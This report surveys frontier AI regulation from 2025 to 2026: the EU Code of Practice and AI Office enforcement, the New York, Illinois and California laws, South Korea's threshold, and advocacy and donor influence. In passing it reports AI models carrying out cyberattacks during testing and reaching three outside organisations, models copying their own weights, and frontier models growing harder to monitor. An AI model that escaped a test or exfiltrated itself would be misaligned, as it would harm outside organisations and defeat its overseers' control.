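2. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others, for example to public health or fundamental rights.
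3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity.
4. It compares the results with risk tiers set out in its framework and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
5. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer adds safeguards or better security and repeats the assessment.
6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would change that conclusion.

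Suppose a company sets three tiers for cyberattacks. A tier 1 model helps a novice exploit known flaws, a tier 2 model finds new flaws by itself, and a tier 3 model can break into a well-defended network without human help. Tests place a new model at tier 2, where the company's framework requires filters and restricted access. With these in place and some margin for error, the company may judge the risk acceptable and release the model. If the tests place the model near tier 3 and the company has no adequate safeguards ready, it must hold the model back or restrict it.

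Companies still choose their own risk tiers and decide what risk is acceptable, much as they do under SB 53. But the Code requires the tiers to be measurable, and the AI Office sees the framework without redactions. Unlike SB 53, the Code also commits signatories to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have found its risks acceptable.

The security measures must at least withstand criminals comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to a million euros. They must also withstand insiders, which under the Code include AI models that try to copy their own weights. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one.

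The deadlines for a first incident report run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

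A thief who copied a model's weights without hurting anybody would therefore trigger a report in Brussels within five days, but none in Sacramento.

### Forecasts as a compliance duty

Measure 1.1 of the Code also requires companies to predict their own progress, by giving "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest risk tier that any of their existing models has reached. The company in the example would have to estimate when it will have a model above tier 2. The estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", so the company could give a 20% chance by June and a 60% chance by December. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and may use surveys or forecasts made jointly with other developers.

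Several other measures also look ahead:

| Measure | What it covers | Exact words |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Yearly review of the framework, including how the company expects to develop and use its models | "over the next 12 months" |
| 3.1 | Evidence from outside the model, for which forecasts are one suggested method | "forecasts concerning the development of algorithmic efficiency, compute use, data availability, and energy use" |
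| 3.5 | Monitoring after release, partly to improve the timeline estimates | "best efforts" |
| 7.3 | Plans for the next six months, including any use of other AI models | "the techniques and assets they intend to use to further develop the model" |

The AI Act gives no dates for the dangers it lists. The Code gives the task of estimating them to the companies, which know their own training plans and can revise an estimate much faster than Parliament can revise a law. If the AI Office learns that a developer expects a tier 3 model within nine months, it can prepare tests and find experts before the model exists.

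The estimates have weaknesses. Each company defines its own tiers, so two companies' forecasts for "tier 3" may concern different abilities. The Code does not specify how likely an event must be before a company reports it, or require companies to score old estimates against what happened. Companies can also leave the estimates out of their published summaries unless publication is necessary to deal with a systemic risk, so outsiders can't easily check them. And a company has some reason to forecast late dates, because the Code requires it to act if it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

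METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a sample framework based mainly on the Code, with a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers. The AI Office set up a taskforce to help signatories apply the Code consistently. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the office discussed how data on models' real-world use and behaviour could support risk assessment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Under Measure 3.5, companies should use the same kind of data to improve their forecasts. The taskforce would be a natural place to produce the joint estimates that the Code allows.

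The AI Office needs its own forecasts to judge these. When the Code came out, the Code's chairs complained that it was "nobody's job" at the office to follow the frontier and work out what it meant for the office's work. They wanted a foresight unit staffed by people with experience of frontier AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the office was at least presenting a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to its advisory forum.

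### Who signed and who refused

The Code had 29 signatories when the taskforce began, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the newsletter item *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It objected to the rest of the Code, especially the copyright rules, and said it would show compliance with the corresponding parts of the Act in other ways.

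Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Code does go into more detail than the Act, since it covers risk tiers and timeline estimates, which Article 55 doesn't mention. But Meta must still comply with the Act, and the Commission has said that non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detailed answers (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

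### What the Omnibus delayed

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed that November and the EU adopted in 2026, delayed only the high-risk rules. It moved the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

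Supporters' main practical argument for the delay was that neither the technical standards nor the bodies that check products against them were ready. They also wanted to reduce paperwork and protect European competitiveness. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the high-risk rules demand too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they only gave Brussels more time.

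The argument about missing standards is much weaker for general-purpose models, because their developers had been under the new duties since August 2025 and could already use the Code to comply. The European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights also called for strong enforcement of AI rules, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Omnibus therefore kept 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. It also gave the AI Office more duties, including sole supervision of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

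### What changed on 2 August 2026

For the first year the Commission could talk to developers about their duties but could not compel them to do anything. Now it can:

- demand documents and information under Article 91
- evaluate a model under Article 92, with access through an online interface or to the source code, and appoint independent experts to help
- require a developer under Article 93 to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model
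- fine a developer under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Under the 3% limit, a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could face a fine of 600 million euros, whereas the maximum under SB 53 is 1 million dollars per violation. The 15-million-euro limit applies only to companies with a turnover below 500 million euros. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or 7.5 million euros for withholding information or access, but Article 101 applies the same 3% limit to those failures as to the others.

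If a developer offers adequate commitments during talks about a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter without a full investigation and fine, as it does in competition cases. The AI Office has described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool.

Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Grok 4, released in July 2025, appears to qualify for this later deadline, while many less capable models released a month later do not.

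### Staff and expertise

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a New York Times figure of about 40 people in the AI safety unit by late September, compared with the 36 reported in July 2026. The Code's chairs had called for 100 people in that unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. Pour Demain, a think tank, found the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

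The chairs drafted the safety chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. Forty people would then give each company between three and eight supervisors. A serious evaluation would be hard for a team of that size, because it would have to rerun tests, read source code and search for risks the developer had missed, and few people can do this well. The chairs pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying well above normal government salaries and hiring quickly. They thought the Commission would lose such people if it kept its usual procedures.

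The unit has some outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. The AI Office also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs had requested a year earlier. Whistleblowers can reveal omissions from a company's report that a small staff might never find by itself.

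### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. She did not name the recipients. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules.

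On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

The Commission made more specific requests in October. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the cyberattacks by their models. Anthropic's model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had voluntarily supplied documents that the AI Office found insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU,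 and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By early December, the Commission had announced no compulsory evaluation, corrective order, recall or fine under these rules.

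The Commission had not announced that it had designated any model as posing systemic risk, and its August announcement on AI Act enforcement names none. Reports that it formally designated ChatGPT concern the Digital Services Act, under which it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. But models above the AI Act's compute threshold face the stricter duties even without a designation.

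Four months is a short time for EU enforcement. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but imposed no fines in the first year. Critics think frontier AI develops too quickly for enforcement at this pace. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. In an open letter, Pour Demain and other groups urged the EU to be ready to use all its powers, including fines and market withdrawal. They also wanted the EU itself to check companies' claims about compute and test results, since the strictest duties depend largely on companies' own reports.

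### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can punish anyone for the summer's incidents. The Act exempts models still in development, and the attacks began in tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt.

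People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this view, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The exemption is also harder to claim for a model that is already on sale. Stan reported that one of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship. OpenAI had removed some of Sol's safeguards for the test, but the Code generally treats such versions as part of the same model when a company assesses systemic risk. A court could still take a narrower view, because a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to a model the Act excludes.

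## New York, Illinois and South Korea, 2025 to 2026

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, three months before California's passed SB 53. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reported that the Senate approved it almost unanimously on 12 June 2025. The first version, sponsored mainly by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. By March 2026 New York had replaced most of the text with provisions from SB 53. Illinois then adopted much the same provisions and added a yearly audit.

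### The RAISE Act as New York first passed it

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above 100 million dollars, the same two conditions as the final SB 1047. It also covered smaller models distilled from these if the smaller model's own compute cost more than 5 million dollars. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about 70 million dollars for 10^26 operations, 5 million dollars would buy about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of the main threshold.

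The distillation clause was narrow because the duties applied only to companies that had spent more than 100 million dollars in total on compute for frontier models. A start-up that spent 6 million dollars distilling another company's best model would have had no duties. In practice, the clause would have stopped a leading developer from releasing a small, capable copy of its own model without following the rules.

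The bill barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, through weapons of mass destruction or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. Deployment included the developer's own use of a model, except for development, evaluation or legal compliance. Harm from a person's misuse of the model counted only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. This limit would have met much of Andrew Ng's objection that a motor manufacturer cannot stop its customers from building bombs.

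Developers also had to write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted copy. When testing a model, they had to consider whether it would become more dangerous if somebody modified it, combined it with other software or ran it "with increased computational resources". The last of these conditions covered inference compute, which the bill's compute threshold did not count. The developer of a reasoning model would therefore have had to consider what the model could do with a thousand attempts at a problem as well as with one.

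### The deal with Governor Hochul

Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it the following year, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the first text and put a new one in its place:

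| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and 100 million dollars of compute, plus some distilled models | Above 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | More than 100 million dollars spent on compute for frontier models | More than 500 million dollars in annual revenue |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk was unreasonable | No limit |
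| Report on each new model | Not required | Required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10 million dollars, then 30 million for later violations | 1 million dollars, then 3 million |
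| Injunctions | Available to the Attorney General | Not mentioned |

For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a repeated violation fell from 0.6% of that revenue to 0.06%.

The amendments kept the June bill's 72-hour deadline, which is much shorter than California's 15 days, but applied it to fewer events. Under the June text, a developer had to report a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of its controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The Hugging Face attack would probably have met that test. The amended law uses SB 53's four types of incident, so a similar attack would raise the same doubts in New York as it did in California.

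Cooley also lists a yearly audit and a section on whistleblowers among the provisions New York dropped, but the June text contains neither. Cooley may have been describing an earlier draft, since senators amended the bill twice before passing it.

New York gained a specialised regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting or publication requirements, so it can respond to some developments without waiting for the legislature. California's Office of Emergency Services lacks this power. The New York office probably can't change the compute threshold, which is in the statute, but it can use the yearly reports it must publish from 2028 to recommend changes.

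Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office, naming their main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the law gives the office no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is 1,000 dollars a day, plus any unpaid fees.

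### Illinois adds a yearly audit

Illinois legislators moved much faster. In May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four amendments to Senate Bill 315, which had been idle for a year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May and the House by 110 to 0 on 27 May. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July, eight weeks after the first amendment. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

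Copying an existing law saves drafting time, but companies still need time to prepare. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its requirements for safety frameworks and audits begin on 1 January 2028. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they will be about 11 times larger by that second date than when Pritzker signed the Act.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The process has several steps:

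1. The company chooses an auditor with demonstrated competence and access to experts in frontier model safety.
2. The auditor sees all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The company may make it work on the premises and forbid it to copy anything.
3. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks and disclosure, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls.
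4. Within 30 days, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

The auditor therefore sees more than the state does. The audit also does not cover the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections of the Act.

If a company promises in its framework to test every model for biological weapons risks before release, but tests only four of the five models it releases, the auditor must report the missing test. If the company says only that it "may" consult outside experts, it can consult none without breaking a promise. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) found similarly vague commitments in several developers' frameworks. A company can also keep a precise promise and still release a dangerous model. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged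 this in WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) and called for outside judgements on whether models are ready for release.

### The objections to the audit

Opponents argued that nobody was yet qualified to do the audits. NetChoice objected in *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that frontier model audits had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods, yet companies would face penalties of up to $3 million. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) wrote in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute describes a profession that does not exist. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

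The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that the 2028 start leaves time to develop methods, and that the law will create demand for auditors. It also pointed out that the audit is modest, because checking whether a company kept its promises is easier than deciding whether a model is safe. This is a good answer to TechNet where the promises are specific. But an auditor must still judge whether compliance was "substantial" or internal controls were adequate, and the Act's reference to "generally accepted auditing standards" gives little help until such standards exist for AI safety.

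*Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports two objections from Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups. He called the audits expensive for firms with few or no lawyers, though few such firms have 500 million dollars in revenue, the threshold for an audit. His better argument was that, as the industry grows, more companies will pass that threshold, and small firms that build on large open models may find that their versions count as frontier models. Those small firms would have to publish basic reports and report incidents, but would not need audits.

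Developers also choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor that hopes to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The Act addresses part of this by forbidding either party to have a financial interest in the other, banning payment that depends on the result, and requiring the auditor to disclose conflicts of interest. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that an auditor's reputation is at stake, and gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the fraud at its client Enron came out. But Arthur Andersen had approved Enron's accounts despite that risk.

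The audit section does not stop a company from replacing a strict auditor the next year. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering the Act. It could have funded audits the same way and chosen the auditors itself. In other states, according to the Transparency Coalition, Virginia legislators ordered a study of licensing for AI auditors, and California legislators drew up measures for auditing standards and a public register.

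### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, together with a presidential decree that fills in many of its details. The Act covers far more than frontier models, but it places special safety duties on companies responsible for AI systems whose total training compute reaches a threshold set in the decree. That threshold is reportedly 10^26 operations, the same as in the American state laws and ten times the EU's figure. These companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. Because the threshold is so high, the duties probably affect foreign developers more than South Korean ones.

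Countries without a frontier developer rarely impose binding duties on model developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in its sample were in binding law. Most binding duties applied to companies that use or sell AI systems. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to evaluate their models.

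### One template for three states

New York and Illinois copied SB 53's main duties for large frontier developers, from the safety framework to incident reports. The three laws differ mainly in what they add:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations, with most duties only above 500 million dollars of revenue | Same | Same |
| Further duties | Whistleblower protection | Disclosure statement every two years, share of the regulator's costs | Yearly disclosure statement, share of the regulator's costs, whistleblower protection, yearly audit |
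| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | Same as New York |
| Maximum penalty | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars, then 3 million | Same as New York |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
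| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for violations of the main duties.

Illinois legislators wanted a common standard, so the similarity does not mean that three legislatures separately reached the same forecast. OpenAI told the legislators that aligned state laws could set a national direction. The legislators estimated that the three states have about 20% of the country's population but 40% of its AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concluded that the laws are already a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere. Kudon objected to the audit partly because it departed from the shared template.

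Legislators' expectations changed more than the laws they wrote. In 2024 Wiener had defended SB 1047 as a law for models that did not yet exist. New York's findings still described dangerous capabilities as something that might emerge, but in Illinois, Wisor testified that three leading companies had found that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said the harms were not theoretical and cited an AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack on a water utility. The law probably covers neither example, because it uses SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. Although Illinois considered the dangers present, its law, apart from the audit, imposes much the same duties that California had designed to gather evidence about future dangers.

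All three laws also omit the provisions New York dropped, so none prohibits the release of a dangerous model or covers a distilled model whose own training stays below 10^26 operations, even if a large developer makes it from its best model. Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania warned in Schweikert's report that such modest standards could become the long-term norm. A shared template makes this more likely, because a state that goes further has to defend doing so, as Illinois did with audits.

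New York and Illinois copied California's definition of an incident, and with it several gaps in the reporting rules. Schwab and colleagues cite an earlier comparison which found that California's SB 53 has no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. New York's new office could probably require some of the missing information by rule, but California and Illinois would probably have to amend their laws.

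## Advocacy groups as drafters, sponsors and campaigners, 2022 to 2026

SB 53, the law that New York and Illinois copied, had three outside sponsors: Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. They are small organisations, and Encode had three staff in 2025. Critics saw them as the public face of a few rich donors, while the groups thought they were opposing a far richer industry. By 2026 both sides were spending tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections.

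### What a sponsor does in California

In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the member whose name is on it. California calls that legislator the author, as Micheli (2024) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*. A sponsor there is usually the person or group that brought the legislator the idea or the text. The Office of Legislative Counsel's *Glossary* defines a sponsor as whoever "develops a measure and advocates its passage". The state's lawyers still draft the bill, and the author can accept amendments that the sponsors dislike.

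Groups disagree about what sponsoring a bill involves. A California Labor Federation official told KQED that it meant working closely with the bill's author and running a public campaign. The legislative director of a taxpayers' association said, "Sponsorship means we take ownership."

Sponsorship is at least visible, because committee analyses name the sponsors. Other states and governments show less of who wrote what:

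- In Albany and Springfield, as in Congress, the sponsor is a legislator. Lobbyists must register, and in Illinois anyone can file a slip for or against a bill, but neither record shows who suggested the wording.
- In Washington, lobbyists report every quarter what they were paid and which bills they worked on, but not the text they proposed.
- In Brussels, only the Commission can propose a law. Groups answer its consultations and send draft amendments to members of Parliament. A public register shows their budgets and some of their meetings.

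### Who contributed what to SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener became interested in AI risk at discussion evenings in San Francisco, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which relied on anonymous supporters of the bill. After publishing his outline in September 2023, he looked for organisations to help turn it into a full bill. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the three sponsors put "additional technical meat on the bones". He added that Wiener was closely involved in the details himself and did not simply defer to the sponsors.

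Of the three sponsors, the Action Fund probably supplied much of the technical knowledge. It is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit led by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks. Encode (then called Encode Justice), a youth movement founded by teenagers, recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union to the campaign. Economic Security California Action, part of a progressive network concerned with sharing wealth more widely, contributed CalCompute, the public computing cluster. According to a release on the California State Senate's website, CalCompute would let start-ups, researchers and community groups take part in developing large AI models.

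CalCompute is the clearest case of a group's proposal becoming part of a bill, because it has no other obvious source. Most of the safety provisions have other obvious sources. Calvin said the bill turned companies' voluntary commitments into law, and that its three categories of risk followed Biden's executive order, which was also the source of the 10^26 threshold. The sponsors' main contribution to the safety provisions was to make these existing ideas binding.

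They also asked for less than many of their allies wanted. Calvin said people in AI safety had discussed licensing, government testing and strict liability (which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful), but SB 1047 contained none of these.

### What happened to particular clauses

Legislative records show when clauses entered and left the two California bills:

| Clause | Where it appeared | What happened to it |
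|---|---|---|
| CalCompute | SB 1047, from 2024 | Carried into SB 53 and enacted |
| Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | SB 1047, February 2024 | Removed in August 2024 |
| Yearly outside audits | SB 1047, final text | Left out of SB 53, but adopted in Illinois |
| Attorney General's power to update the definition of a large developer | SB 53, July 2025 | Replaced by yearly advice to the legislature |
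| Whistleblower protection for contractors | SB 53, July 2025 | Removed in September 2025 |

Anthropic had objected to the Frontier Model Division because it doubted California could find enough money and technical talent to run it. Calvin saw some merit in this, and said legislators also wanted to save money because the state had a large budget deficit. The company's request and the deficit both gave legislators a reason to remove the division, so its removal does not show how much influence Anthropic had by itself.

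The sponsors of SB 53 could campaign for the ideas of Newsom's own advisers, which made another veto harder to justify. Encode AI (2025) did so when it welcomed the July 2025 amendments. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) called the signing the end of a "multi-year campaign".

Some people stayed involved from one bill to the next. Calvin moved from the Action Fund to Encode and worked on SB 53 there. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project helped shape the Illinois law, which added the audits that SB 53 left out. This continuity helps explain how an idea that failed in one state could return in another within a year.

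### New York and Washington

Outside groups' role in drafting New York's RAISE Act is less well documented than their role in California. Encode campaigned for the bill, but no document comparable to a California committee analysis names an outside drafter, and the bill was closely identified with Assemblymember Alex Bores, a former computer engineer. New York later took provisions from SB 53, so it still drew on the California sponsors' work.

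In Washington, the Center for AI Policy wrote a complete model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, and published it in April 2024. The bill would have created a federal agency to license the most dangerous AI systems, with emergency powers to stop them. Congress did not take it up, and the center ran out of money and closed in 2025. The proposal was much stricter than SB 1047 and had no legislator like Wiener behind it, who had asked for help with a bill he already wanted to write.

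### The campaigns in Brussels

In August 2021, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from technology, responded to the Commission's proposal for the AI Act by asking the EU to cover general-purpose AI. France's draft extended duties to general-purpose AI nearly a year later. In March 2023, FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The following month, leading negotiators from the European Parliament wrote that they found parts of the letter alarmist but shared its central concern, and promised rules tailored to powerful AI models.

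That reply shows that the letter reached the people drafting the law, but not that it persuaded them, since ChatGPT had already made general-purpose AI a political priority.

The Future Society, a think tank, published a plan for tiered rules in September 2023, shortly before EU negotiators agreed on tiers. The resemblance is weak evidence that the plan influenced them, because the EU already had a tiered law for online platforms. In 2024, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded the think tank as a supporter of SB 1047.

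Companies also tried to influence the Act. OpenAI told EU officials in September 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that TIME obtained. The final Act regulates general-purpose models, as FLI wanted, but does not include the automatic high-risk classification that OpenAI opposed.

### What the groups said about timing

The sponsors rarely said when they expected dangerous AI to arrive. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that compared the "risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war but gave no date. FLI's letter came closer to a forecast, but its claim that AI systems were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks" was about the present.

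The Center for AI Policy had a more direct connection to forecasting through its founder, Thomas Larsen, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. In that scenario, published in April 2025, AI takes over most AI research in 2027. It appeared a year after the model bill, so it shows what Larsen expected by then, not necessarily what he believed when the center was drafting the bill.

During the SB 1047 campaign, Calvin told KQED that people could support the bill without finding the most extreme scenarios plausible. This helped the sponsors build a broad coalition of backers, including the Service Employees International Union and the AI start-ups Imbue and Notion. Dean Ball, the researcher who had worked with AIPI on its poll, pointed out that some of the actors Encode recruited dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. A campaign can keep such allies by avoiding dates, but this gives outsiders few predictions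 to check.

### The charge against the donors

The largest funder of work on AI risk was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety roughly $10 million in 2022 and 2023. Politico reported in 2023 that it had also given RAND more than $15 million that year and funded a programme that placed AI advisers in congressional offices. FLI had a separate source of money in Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave it tokens worth more than $600 million in 2021.

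Critics concluded that a few donors with the same fears were paying for the research, the lobbying and some of the government's advice. Anthropic's connections to these donors added to the suspicion. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company shapes rules to suit itself, for example by making them too costly for smaller rivals.

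The charge is largely right about funding, which matters because a legislator who hears the same warning from a think tank, an adviser and a lobbyist may not realise that one donor supports all three. But it explains the California bills less well. Economic Security California Action had its own priorities and came from outside this network. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic asked legislators to weaken it, which counts against the claim that the bill was a plan to protect the leading AI companies.

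Opponents also accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest because he held shares in an AI safety company that might have profited from the bill. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave up about $20 million of equity in response.

Opponents of SB 1047 also had influential allies. Astral Codex Ten points to Ron Conway, a technology investor who gave $200,000 to help Governor Newsom survive a 2021 recall election and apparently lobbied against the bill. Conway had access to Newsom, but there is no direct evidence that this caused the veto.

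### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin made this public in October, after Newsom had signed the bill, and said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits, including FLI and The Midas Project, the watchdog that later accused the company of violating SB 53.

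OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. Encode said it had received no money from Musk. OpenAI had more reason to ask FLI, because Musk had given it $10 million in 2015.

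Kwon's explanation does not cover everything OpenAI requested. Encode's funding was relevant to a dispute with Musk, but its communications about SB 53 had little obvious connection to OpenAI's corporate structure. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Responding to a subpoena is expensive for such a small organisation, even if it produces nothing. The subpoena evidently did not stop Encode from campaigning, since SB 53 passed the following month.

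### Two networks of political committees

Leading the Future also began in August 2025. It is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network started with about $100 million and wants light regulation under a single national law. Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily against unfriendly candidates in 2024.

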